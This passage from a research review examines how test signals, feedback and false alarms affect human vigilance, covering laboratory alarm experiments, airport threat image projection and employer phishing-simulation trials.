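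A second experiment examined how closely the test images must match the real target. People looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test images. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, frequent test images drew people's gaze toward items that resembled the test target. People did not inspect more items or need less evidence. Testing for one kind of threat may therefore do little to help people detect another.

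These results don't fully agree on how the remedy works. The longer search times in the first experiment suggest that people gave up later, but the eye movements in the third show no increase in the number of items inspected. Wolfe had earlier found that bursts lowered the threshold for calling something a target, while Becker and colleagues saw no such change. The remedy may work differently for pictures of letters and cluttered bags.

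Becker's students also saw many scattered test images, enough to raise the overall share of pictures with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. A screener would need to see one test image for every five real bags to match that proportion of test images. Real weapons and tumours are also far rarer than 1 in 10, so it is unclear how much a more realistic number of test images would help.

Other studies have mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared inserted test images with double screening, in which two people examine each image, and found no improvement in sensitivity. This leaves open whether test images help someone who works alone. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with pictures of skin lesions, found that the prevalence and feedback in one set of pictures influenced people's decisions in the next. This supports using short bursts, because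 the benefit may outlast the burst.

### What feedback teaches people

Wilkinson's results suggest that feedback matters more than the number of signals. Becker and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a fourth experiment, on whether test images need feedback to work. They attribute the benefit to people's impression that targets are more common, not to feedback alone.

One way to reconcile the two results is that feedback may matter most when people would otherwise miss many of the test signals. When Wilkinson gave no feedback, people caught 47 per cent of the real signals. If they caught the identical artificial ones at the same rate, they knew of about 23 of the 48 signals in the hour. Full feedback would have roughly doubled that number. A letter T that stays on the screen is easier to find, so people probably noticed most of the test images without being told.

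Feedback can also do harm. When people get feedback on every ordinary picture, nearly all of it confirms that there was nothing to find, and they learn how rare targets are. Caruso and colleagues review several studies in which this made performance worse. In one test of spotting road hazards, people became reluctant to report rare hazards only when they received feedback. In Wolfe's bursts, by contrast, people got feedback only when targets were frequent, so they overestimated how common targets were.

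False feedback can inflate that idea further. Schwark and colleagues told searchers that they had missed targets in some pictures that contained none, and detection improved. Kunar and colleagues gave people doing a mammogram task summaries that exaggerated their misses, and they became too ready to report cancer. Test signals have a similar effect, but the feedback on each case is true because the missed target was really there.

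Researchers disagree about whether feedback works mainly by informing people or motivating them. Older experiments pointed to motivation, because even inaccurate feedback improved performance. Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, tried to separate the two effects. They had 119 students watch pairs of digits for half an hour and press a key when the digits were the same or differed by one. Some students saw their response time and whether they had made a hit, a miss or a false report, while others saw only a smiling or angry face. Students who got the detailed feedback responded faster than those who got no feedback, but students who saw only faces did not.

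Neither kind of feedback affected accuracy. However, nobody's performance declined during the half-hour, so the task may have been too easy for feedback to make a difference. In an earlier review, Diaz and colleagues found that feedback on accuracy tends to improve detection but slow people down, while feedback on speed does the reverse. An employer who wants quick responses would therefore have to tell people their response times, at some risk to accuracy.

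Arrabito and colleagues cite a 1962 experiment by Wiener in which people detected more signals as feedback increased, but made the most false reports when feedback was partial. Partial feedback may still prepare people better than continuous feedback for a time without any. In older experiments, people's performance declined more when feedback stopped if they had received it continuously rather than only some of the time.

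### From faint signals to loud alarms

Nearly all of these experiments used signals that are easy to miss, and the benefits may depend on that. In another experiment, Reece adjusted the difference between long and short lines to each student's eyesight. Over an hour, detection fell among students who could pick out the longer line 60 or 75 per cent of the time, but not significantly among those who could do so 90 per cent of the time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* likewise reports that stronger and longer-lasting signals make performance steadier, and that making a signal longer stops helping at about four seconds. A fire bell is loud and usually lasts longer than that, so people's ability to notice it declines little, which leaves little decline for test signals to prevent.

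The search experiments complicate this slightly, because people miss rare targets even when they are easy to see, such as a horizontal line among vertical ones. People have to be looking to notice these targets, as they do with a warning light in a corner of a control panel, whereas a siren reaches people who are looking elsewhere. The results therefore probably apply better to panels and screens than to bells. Even a modest change of task can change the effect, though. Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) report in *No stone unturned* that rarity affects people differently when they have to move objects to find a target than when they search by eye.

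The bigger difference is in what people learn from the test. After an artificial sonar target, operators learn that there was something on the display and that they were right to report it, or should have. After a fire-alarm test, people learn that there was no fire. The sonar feedback encourages people to respond next time, while the fire-alarm feedback may discourage them, even if both tests are unannounced and the feedback is equally prompt. To get the same benefit from a fire-alarm test, the organiser would have to treat leaving the building as the correct response and tell people how quickly they did it.

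Responding also took almost no effort in these experiments, because people only had to press a button from their seats. A real alarm may require someone to stop a production line or walk down twenty flights of stairs. Test signals that help a sonar operator notice a faint trace sooner may not make the same operator any more likely to get out of bed for a fire bell.

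## Experiments in which alarms often prove false

In the watchkeeping experiments, people who reported a test signal learned that they had been right to report it. In other psychology experiments, people respond to an alarm and usually discover that nothing was wrong. These experiments measure the cry-wolf effect fairly directly, but they apply to alarm tests only if people treat a test as a false alarm.

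### Cancelled threats

In the earliest of these experiments, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people that a painful electric shock was coming, cancelled it, and observed how they reacted to further warnings. According to the science magazine Nautilus, every false alarm made people trust the warnings less. Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) became the founding text of this research.

In one version, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and people had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Because few people let the first warning pass and acted later, the result raises doubts about rules like the University of Surrey's, which rely on residents to ignore a bell at first and leave after twenty seconds. Breznitz suspected that the relationship between fear and protective action depended mainly on when people made the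 decision, and used instructions to control that timing in the next experiment.

Researchers need to measure fear and action separately, because people can become calmer without doubting the danger. In Hess and Breznitz's *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, 96 people waited six minutes for an unavoidable shock. Half also had to do a second stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. Their heart rates then showed less fear, although the shock was as certain as before. So residents whose hearts no longer race when they hear a siren will not necessarily be slower to leave.

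### How often people respond

Later researchers mostly counted responses instead. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students responded to roughly the proportion of alarms that they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

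The alarms also had three levels of urgency, from a green light with a mild sound to a red light with an insistent one. Bliss (1993) found in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a doctoral dissertation on the same students, that urgency and the difficulty of the main task both modestly affected how often, how fast and how accurately people responded.

In a companion study, telling people that false alarms were rarer reversed the cry-wolf effect, and so did making the alarms more urgent. Habituation to a sound shouldn't depend on what people believe about it, so if information alone restores the response, much of the loss was probably due to distrust.

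Probability matching is an odd strategy, although it may feel like a compromise between wasting time and ignoring a warning. Suppose that 30 per cent of alarms are true, people cannot tell which, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who ignores every alarm will be right 70 per cent of the time. Someone who responds to a random 30 per cent will be right only 58 per cent of the time, because they will miss 70 per cent of the real alarms and respond to 30 per cent of the false ones.

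Response speed may fall more abruptly than response rate. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Getty and others in which people mostly responded quickly when 39 per cent or more of the alarms were true, but slowly when only 25 per cent were. If that pattern is general, false alarms in a building could increase for some time without visibly slowing responses, and then a few more could slow them sharply.

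### What happens when people can check

The experiments by Manzey and colleagues are the most useful because they covered a wide range of alarm reliability and varied whether people could check an alarm before acting on it. Students ran a simulated chemical plant in which about six containers a minute passed through a quality control station. A red light meant the product was probably faulty, and a green light meant it was fine. The students had five seconds to send a container back for reworking or let it pass. Meanwhile, they earned points on a second task by working out how much of each chemical to order.

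The detector always caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers changed only how common faults were, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were true. Each student practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every mistake, and then saw the exact figures for the detector's performance. The students therefore knew how far to trust the detector, whereas few people in an office or a control room know this about their alarms.

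| Experiment | Students | Could they check an alarm? | Other tasks | Most common response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | One | Ignore it |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | Check it |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | Check it |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | Two | Ignore it |

In the first experiment, students for whom 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true responded to almost all of them. When 10 per cent were true, students responded to an average of only about 16 per cent of alarms by the second half of the session. But individual students differed widely. Of the 35 for whom half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of them, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

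The 16 who gave up on the alarms made a reasonable choice. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so ignoring every alarm earned the most when most were false. It also left more time for the ordering task. With 10 per cent of alarms true, a student should respond to all of them if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false report, as it often would be in a real plant.

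The results were different when students could check whether an alarm was true. In the second experiment, 32 students had alarms that were true only 10 or 30 per cent of the time. None of them ignored as many as nine in ten alarms, and only two ignored more than half in the second part of the session. They checked nearly all of them. As a result, the students with the least reliable alarms made the most accurate decisions. Students made the right decision on about 98 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were true, and on about 82 per cent when 70 per cent were true, because at 70 per cent they often trusted the alarm without checking.

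Checking slowed the students down. When half the alarms or fewer were true, students who could check completed about a fifth fewer orders than those who couldn't (60.5 on average, against 74.7). Each check took about eight seconds, which doesn't matter for a container on a conveyor but might for a gas leak. The unreliable alarms had made the students slower to act, but still willing to. The cost calculation predicts the same for a building with unlabelled weekly tests and an easy way to check.

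In the third experiment, making the check take nearly twice as long had surprisingly little effect. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms.

Extra work had a larger effect. The fourth experiment added a third task, in which students opened and closed valves in the right order to replace coolant. When 10 per cent of alarms were true, students now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90 per cent. When 30 per cent were true, checking was still the most common response. Bliss and Dunn had also found, in an experiment in 2000, that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect. Measurements of operators' response to alarms on a quiet shift may therefore overestimate how well they would respond on a busy one.

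The check in these experiments was always accurate. A fire warden who looks down a corridor and sees no smoke learns much less, so checking may offer less protection in a building than in the simulated plant. The students also had no reason to fear being hurt, but they were more anxious to avoid misses than the points justified. They checked alarms that were probably false far more often than alarms that were probably true, although both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty. Real danger would presumably make people even more cautious.

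Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm when they can't check whether it is real and missing a real one would be serious. Airline pilots already work under such a rule when their collision-avoidance system tells them to climb or descend. SUNY Plattsburgh likewise requires people to leave whenever the bell sounds, even during a test.

### Trust in silence

An alarm system also gives people information when it is quiet. In the simulated plant, false alarms made students less willing to act on a red light but did not make them doubt a green one. They began to doubt green lights only when the detector missed too many faulty containers. Some other experiments have found that false alarms can damage people's trust in both the alarm and its silence.

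Missed alarms can make people more cautious. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, people spent points on protection against extreme weather over ten seasons. Compared with people who had accurate forecasts, those who often got false alarms bought less protection, while those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more. The latter group did so whether or not they had received a warning, because they had stopped believing forecasts that gave no warning.

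This complicates the comparison between testing an alarm and leaving it untested. An untested alarm is more likely to fail without anyone noticing, and after one such failure people may stop assuming that silence means safety. They would then be more careful, but would also have to spend time looking for hazards the alarm was supposed to detect.

### Too many alarms, or too many false ones

A control room with many false alarms usually has many alarms in total, so it is hard to tell which causes problems. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues varied the two separately in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. Their 45 participants watched messages scroll down a screen and classified each as one of four target alarms or a non-target. In their spare moments, they compared pairs of rotated shapes. The messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2, 6 or 10 per cent of them were targets.

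The share of targets made no significant difference to how well people picked them out. People did worse with one message a second than with one every four or eight seconds, but there was no significant difference between the two slower speeds.

This seems to contradict both the cry-wolf effect and the finding that searchers miss more targets when targets are rare. The design probably explains much of the contradiction. People had to sort every message, so they couldn't choose to ignore messages they thought weren't worth reading. The experiment therefore measured how well they recognised an alarm and revealed little about whether they believed it. It also compared a narrow range of shares, with only five people in each of the nine groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

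The result on speed still applies to maintenance. If a job sets off a burst of expected alarms, even a crew that trusts the system completely may miss a real alarm among them because they come too quickly. One message a second is not extreme, since Stanton and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident at a nuclear power station.

But they doubt that suppressing alarms is the answer. In a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita, an advanced display cut the number of alarms by 80 per cent, yet operators took longer to bring the plant under control and made more control actions. The display also colour-coded the alarms, so the suppression may not have been the cause. Alarms that need no action can still help operators follow what a plant is doing, which is a reason to label test alarms instead of hiding them.

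### Advice that is usually wrong but worth following

Ignoring false alarms was sensible in the simulated plant, but *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a cry-wolf effect that cost people money. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), 354 students played the role of a company that salts a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Some students got advice from a computer on whether to salt.

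In one condition the computer recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of those warnings (64 per cent) were false. In another it recommended salting 56 times, and 38 of the warnings (68 per cent) were false. Students who got the additional false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less. The effect was moderate.

Following the advice would have saved money on average in both conditions. Salting cost $1,000 and avoided a $5,000 penalty if there was a freeze, so it was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was above 20 per cent. Even in the condition with more false alarms, 32 per cent of the warnings were true, so each salting avoided about $1,600 in penalties on average. People can therefore lose faith in an alarm that is still well worth heeding. It's less clear that the share of false alarms was responsible, because the students with more false alarms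 also received 11 more warnings in all and may have tired of them.

Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. Similarly, when a test is announced, people learn that the chance of a hazard behind that alarm is close to zero, and they can infer that an unannounced alarm deserves a different response.

### Whether an announced test counts as a false alarm

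*False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre, reports that warnings of hazards with a high proportion of false alarms have become less effective at prompting action over time. Whether weekly tests add to that proportion depends on whether people think of them as false alarms. A test and a false alarm may sound identical, and there is no fire in either case, but people may briefly think they are in danger during a false alarm, which they don't during a test that they know about.

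The main reason to think that announced tests do little harm to trust is that, unlike false alarms, they don't signal danger, so people should not count them when judging how often the alarm is right. Announced tests are also not very similar to Breznitz's experiments, because they involve no threat that is later cancelled. The students in the simulated plant lost points when they responded to a false alarm, whereas the Tuesday bell only interrupts an office worker for a few seconds.

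Explanations may help too. *Cry Wolf* has a chapter on attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms. If explaining an alarm afterwards can protect trust, explaining it in advance should work at least as well.

Routine tests could slow responses to real alarms even when everyone knows they are tests. People habituate to a sound by hearing it repeatedly without consequence, and knowing the reason for it may not prevent this. In the experiment with pictures of Batman, dismissing routine notices made people more likely to click through a similar-looking security warning. The notices were ordinary messages that needed no serious attention, much like a weekly bell, rather than false alarms.

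Labels can also fail, because some people never see the notice and others remember only that the alarm "goes off sometimes". Stanton and colleagues cite a proposal by Hale and Glendon that after repeated false alarms, people first assume the next alarm is false too. Tests could similarly lead people to assume first that an alarm is a test, which would delay their response even if they fully trusted the equipment.

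The closest thing to a comparison comes from Carnation, Washington, a town downstream of a dam with a warning siren. The operator tests the siren every Wednesday at noon, with a spoken announcement that it is a test. On a Tuesday in July 2020, a crew working on the system set it off by accident, and a recorded voice told people that the dam had failed. Nautilus describes roads jammed with residents trying to get out.

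Ten years of Wednesday tests would have meant about 520 soundings without a flood. If people had counted these as false alarms, they would have had almost no reason to leave on that Tuesday, but many did. Over the next four years the town had seven more false alarms. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out if an alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found nobody else coming. Weekly testing began long before 2020, so it probably doesn't explain the change. People knew that a maintenance crew had caused the first false alarm, but this evidently didn't preserve their trust through the later ones.

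But nobody timed the evacuations or counted who left, and in 2020 the spoken message and the passing fire engines may have done more than the siren to make people leave. Some people also mistook the siren for a test, even though it sounded on the wrong day of the week. The director of the town's senior centre recalled realising it was not a test only when city employees began getting into their cars. At least one resident now leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the test, because the siren reminds her of the false alarm when she thought she would drown.

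Carnation's experience suggests that people who know the schedule well can distinguish tests from false alarms for many years. But Carnation is one town, its hazard is unusually frightening, and its test includes a spoken announcement that it is a test. None of the experiments described here directly compared announced tests with false alarms.

Such an experiment would need only small changes to the simulated plant. Three groups could each get 30 real alarms and 30 false ones. The first group would get no others, the second would also get 40 alarms that a message identifies as tests, and the third would get 40 more false alarms. Half the first group's alarms would then be true, compared with 30 per cent of the third's. The second group should respond to unannounced alarms as often as the first if people don't count announced tests as false alarms, and as rarely as the third if they count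 them in full. The difference between the first and third groups should be large enough to detect. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students who responded to only some alarms responded to 66 per cent of them when half were true and 47 per cent when 30 per cent were true.

The researchers would also have to record how quickly people responded, since tests might make people slower to respond without stopping them from responding. The experiment would need to run for weeks, with days between tests, because a half-hour session can't show whether people's reaction to a weekly bell recovers before the next one. The researchers should notify some participants of each test with a message as the alarm sounds, and others with an email the day before, which many of them won't read.

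## Trials of fake threats in live work: baggage screening and phishing tests

An experiment that separates tests from false alarms would have to run for weeks. Airports and large employers already test their staff with fake threats for months or years during normal work, and they keep the results. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, and employers send their staff emails that imitate attempts to steal passwords. Both are blind tests, usually with feedback.

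### How an airport inserts a threat

Threat image projection draws on a library of X-ray pictures of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe a European airport with two such libraries, one for each type of X-ray machine. Each held about 1,000 pictures, most of them of bombs, with four views of every object. The process has five steps:

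1. The software picks a picture at random and a passenger's bag to put it in. At this airport it aimed to do so for 2.9 per cent of bags, or about one in 34.
2. It merges the picture with the X-ray of the bag, putting the threat in a random position.
3. The screener inspects the result and presses a button if it seems to contain something prohibited.
4. A message tells the screener at once whether there was a fake. If there was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without it. If there wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or check it for traces of explosive. Screeners who miss a fake get a message too.
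5. The software records a hit or a miss, and the airport calculates the share of fakes that each screener caught, often every six months.

European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum. Some airports also reward high scores or penalise low ones.

Screeners of checked baggage often work away from the passengers, so the software can show them an X-ray of an entire bag that isn't there. It can also show them harmless bags, which lets the airport count false reports.

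Screeners' average hit rates for fake threats are typically between 80 and 90 per cent, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), even though real bombs are so rare that practically every bomb on the screen is a fake. Someone who judged alarms only by how often they were real would stop looking. The high hit rates fit the prediction that people will keep responding to tests if missing one has bad consequences for them. But screeners also get feedback and presumably want to stop bombs, and the hit rates don't show how much each of these contributes.

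### How many fakes make a fair score

An airport that retrains screeners based on their scores needs to know how much of each score is luck. One screener may get a pistol lying flat in a half-empty rucksack, while another gets a knife seen end-on beneath a laptop.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, checked whether people who scored well on odd days also scored well on even days. For 333 screeners of cabin baggage, the correlation was only 0.19 after one month and 0.33 after seven. Correlations between successive months were higher, but none exceeded 0.58. For screeners of checked baggage, the odd-even correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

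Most of the cabin screeners caught nearly every fake, so a score could show little difference between them. The checked-baggage images were harder, and each bomb always appeared in the same position in a given bag.

Unlike Hofer and Schwaninger, who counted months, Buser and colleagues counted images, using 1.2 million insertions and 728 screeners over four years. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between screeners rather than chance. The usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for an individual.

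| Reliability wanted | Fakes needed, first half-year | Screeners who saw too few | Fakes needed, last half-year | Screeners who saw too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

These numbers follow a standard formula. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 takes 1.71 times as many images, or 159 instead of 93. Screeners saw an average of 345 fakes per half-year over the whole period. But by the end, more of them were working part-time elsewhere or on machines outside the study, and most saw too few fakes to justify sending them for retraining.

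The airport needed more images over time because average hit rates had risen, leaving less room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the pictures. Memory probably explains only part of the rise. Each library held about 250 objects, so by a rough calculation an average screener would have seen each object five or six times in four years. That is enough to remember some of the odder ones, but probably not the whole collection.

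The hit rate also depends on how readily a screener raises the alarm, which seems to have varied widely. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-baggage data, some screeners flagged none of the bags without a fake, while one flagged 19 per cent of them.

### From fake weapons to real ones

Buser and colleagues checked whether screeners' scores on the inserted images predicted their results in covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of 1,184 covert tests, a lower share than for the inserted images. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above the average on the inserted images had nearly 50 per cent better odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent. Earlier evidence was mixed. Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate correlation in one set of data in 2017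 and none in another.

The result shows that people who are good at finding fake guns are also good at finding real ones, which could be true even if they had learned nothing from the fakes. To find out whether inserting images improves detection, an airport would have to switch the software off for some of its screeners and then give everyone covert tests. Neither Buser and colleagues nor Hofer and Schwaninger had such a comparison. The evidence that the software helps therefore still comes largely from laboratory experiments, such as those in which adding extra targets made people find more of the rare ones.

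Covert tests are the closest substitute for real attacks, but the airport had only one for about every thousand inserted images. Real attacks are too rare to calculate a detection rate from, and the software would not have identified them anyway. According to Hofer and Schwaninger, when a screener spots a real gun in a cabin bag, the system logs an alarm with no fake present, just as it does when a screener stops a harmless bag.

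Buser and colleagues warn that the feedback message might also mislead screeners who meet threats only as fakes. When told that a bag contains no fake, these screeners may assume that it is safe. If they have just seen what looks like a bomb, the message should instead be a reason to think the bag is dangerous. The researchers recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners expect some threats to be real, but they did not measure how often screeners make this mistake.

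### Longer shifts and longer exposure

European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports two attempts to find out whether they could work longer.

In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners inspected bags for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and some without. Neither group got worse at detecting threats, although those without breaks reported more distress.

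Each screener did the task twice, once with threats in one out of eight bags and once with threats in half the bags. When threats were more common, screeners caught a larger share of them and made more false reports, so their threshold for reporting a threat had fallen. They knew the share of threats in advance, but their threshold still took about 20 minutes to adjust. They seem to have needed to see the threats to adjust, which is a reason to insert threat images rather than just tell screeners to be alert. But even the lower share was more than four times what the airport's software provided.

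Screeners appeared better at telling threats from harmless items when threats were rare, according to d′, the usual measure of sensitivity. Buser finds this implausible and uses a different measure, which does not assume, as d′ does, that the evidence varies as much among harmless bags as among dangerous ones. Anyone who used d′ to judge whether inserted images help might wrongly conclude that they make screeners worse.

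In the second study, which ran for four months at an airport, 22 screeners could inspect bags for up to an hour at a time and stop whenever they felt tired. Their hit rate on inserted images fell during a session only when they inspected many images a minute. A 2016 analysis by Meuter and Lacherez had found a similar pattern at another airport, where the hit rate fell by 2 percentage points during sessions of up to 30 minutes when the workload was high.

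As sessions went on, Buser's screeners also decided a little faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a search. This suggests that they wanted more evidence before stopping a bag, rather than that they got worse at seeing threats. Sessions averaged about 35 minutes. Since tired screeners could stop, the longest sessions probably came from people who still felt fresh.

The change over the four months matters more for desensitisation. As the study went on, screeners caught a larger share of the fakes, sent more bags for a search and took longer over each image. If they had been tuning out the fakes, we would expect the reverse. But these trends could have other causes, since passengers pack differently as the seasons change and screeners may try harder when they know they are part of a study.

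### Images that look artificial

The software inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a bag with little information about the bag's other contents. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection*, 51 screeners rated 600 fakes from their own airport and judged that 34 per cent had a visible fault or showed an implausible scene. Some bombs seemed to pass through solid objects, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay at a strange angle to everything around them. One example of an implausible scene is a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65 per cent of the images of loose items in trays, but only 8 per cent of the images of bags and other luggage.

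Such images could inflate screeners' scores and, worse, could teach screeners to look for faults in the picture instead of weapons.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the first possibility in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). They showed another 83 screeners the same images, with and without the weapon, among many harmless ones. The miss rate was about 6.5 percentage points lower when the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items, but threats that seemed to pass through something were no easier to find. About one image in six had the odd-angle fault, so removing it from all the airport's images would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

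The scores are therefore about one point too high. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest inserting threats into moderately full bags, where the faults are less common.

Their experiment could not show whether screeners on duty look for faults instead of weapons. If they did, they should do much worse in covert tests, where the weapon is really in the bag and casts a normal shadow. Buser's screeners did worse in covert tests, but the weapons may have been better hidden. In Wilkinson's experiment, added tones helped less when they differed from the real ones, which is another reason to make the fake images realistic.

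### Fakes on security cameras

In *Threat image projection in CCTV* (2007), Neil, Thomas and Baker of the British Home Office proposed doing the same for security camera operators, by superimposing a threat on the live pictures at random moments during a normal shift. In earlier tests, operators had watched recordings and known they were being assessed, so they had probably concentrated harder than usual. The new method would show managers how operators performed when they weren't expecting a test.

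The paper's abstract describes a proposal, not a trial. The nearest test seems to be Donald's experiment, which added artificial incidents to recorded footage rather than a live feed. According to *CCTV*, inserting objects did not help significantly, whether they were generic or closer in meaning to the behaviour people were looking for. On a live feed, an operator might also send a guard after a fake intruder, whereas a fake bomb disappears from an X-ray as soon as the screener presses the button.

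### Fake phishing emails

Phishing emails are made to look as if they come from someone trustworthy, to get the reader to enter a password or open a harmful file. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and record who clicks. People who click are usually taken to a web page explaining that the email was a test and what they should have noticed. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study with more than 13,000 emails, never sent anyone the same message twice, to keep the tests unpredictable.

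Phishing tests resemble threat image projection but differ in three ways. They come perhaps once a month instead of several times an hour, and feedback usually goes only to people who fail. People can also pass by doing nothing, so a low click rate may come from careful readers or from people who never opened the email.

Two large trials have tested whether the training page helps. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a trial at a company with logistics, finance and transport businesses, among others. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Both trials randomly assigned staff to see a training page after clicking or to see none.

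| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Fake emails | 8 each over 15 months | One a month for 8 months |
| Staff who clicked at least once | 32% | 56% |
| Effect of the training page on the click rate | About 0.9 points higher | 1.7 points lower |

In the older trial, staff who could see the page clicked on 3,593 fake emails (about 6.1 per cent of those sent to them), while staff who could not see it clicked on 3,087 (about 5.2 per cent). Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so it is weak evidence for this explanation.

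Ho and colleagues tested four versions of the training page. Two were plain text and two asked questions, with one of each kind general and the other tailored to the email. Staff in the comparison group who clicked saw only an error message. After allowing for the type of email and other differences, the researchers found that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent.

The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent fell for one about holiday policy. An employer that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by 94 per cent even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues suggest that such differences explain some of the better results in earlier studies that had no comparison group.

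That 1.7 points is very little compared with the 43 percentage points by which full feedback raised detection in Wilkinson's experiment. One reason is that few people got any feedback. Only staff who clicked saw the training page, and in a typical month about 10 per cent clicked. Even then, more than half the visits to the page lasted no more than ten seconds, and people completed the training only 24 per cent of the time.

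Staff who had completed a question-and-answer page had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than those who had seen one but not finished it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but people who had finished a plain page showed no such advantage, so the questions may have taught them something. Among people given plain pages, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of clicking. Only people who keep clicking can complete several pages, so this may reflect their tendency to click more than any effect of the pages.

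Repeated tests did not seem to tire people of the training. They completed it 23 per cent of the time on their first visit and 24 per cent on later ones.

Both trials compare tests that come with an explanation to tests that don't. All the groups received the same fake emails, so neither trial shows whether the tests themselves help or harm. An employer deciding whether to send fake emails at all would need a trial with a third group that received none.

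### Whether staff report real attacks

Employers want staff to report a simulated phishing email to the security team instead of clicking on it, and reporting is closer to acting on an alarm.

Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails and found no sign over 15 months that people grew tired of using it. On average, about 10 per cent of the reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Some staff got a message whenever they correctly reported a malicious or fake email, while others heard back only when they had reported a legitimate one. The first group reported more.

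In the last five months, staff also sent the company 918 reports of real phishing emails, but there is no figure for how many they would have sent without the tests.

The published totals allow a rough comparison. Another 6,300 employees who had the button but were not in the experiment reported 4,075 emails, or about 65 per 100 people. Participants reported 3,366 emails, excluding the fake ones, or about 23 per 100 people. People who received the tests therefore appear to have reported far fewer of their other emails.

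It's unclear how worrying this is, because the two groups may not have been alike. Lain and colleagues don't say how the company chose the 6,300, and perhaps more of them worked at desks and received more email. Among participants, office workers reported 22 per cent of the fakes, compared with 8 to 10 per cent for other staff. Most of the emails in question were also harmless messages or spam, so fewer reports could even reflect better judgement. Lain and colleagues conclude that more research is needed on how such tests affect the way people handle real phishing.

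The experiment also tested warning labels above emails, which reduced clicks by about two-thirds, much more than any training page did. But the company put the new labels only on its fake emails, and Lain and colleagues point out that staff might have learned to associate a warning with an exercise. Staff who did could mistake a real attack for a test and ignore its warning.

### Deceptive tests or announced drills

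*On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), by Google's security team, argues that employers should stop trying to fool their staff. It compares phishing tests to early fire drills, which took people by surprise. It argues that survival rates in fires improved when buildings got wider doors, lit exit signs and sprinklers, and when announced training and posted escape plans replaced the surprise drills. Google still runs phishing tests every year because US rules for government cloud services require them.

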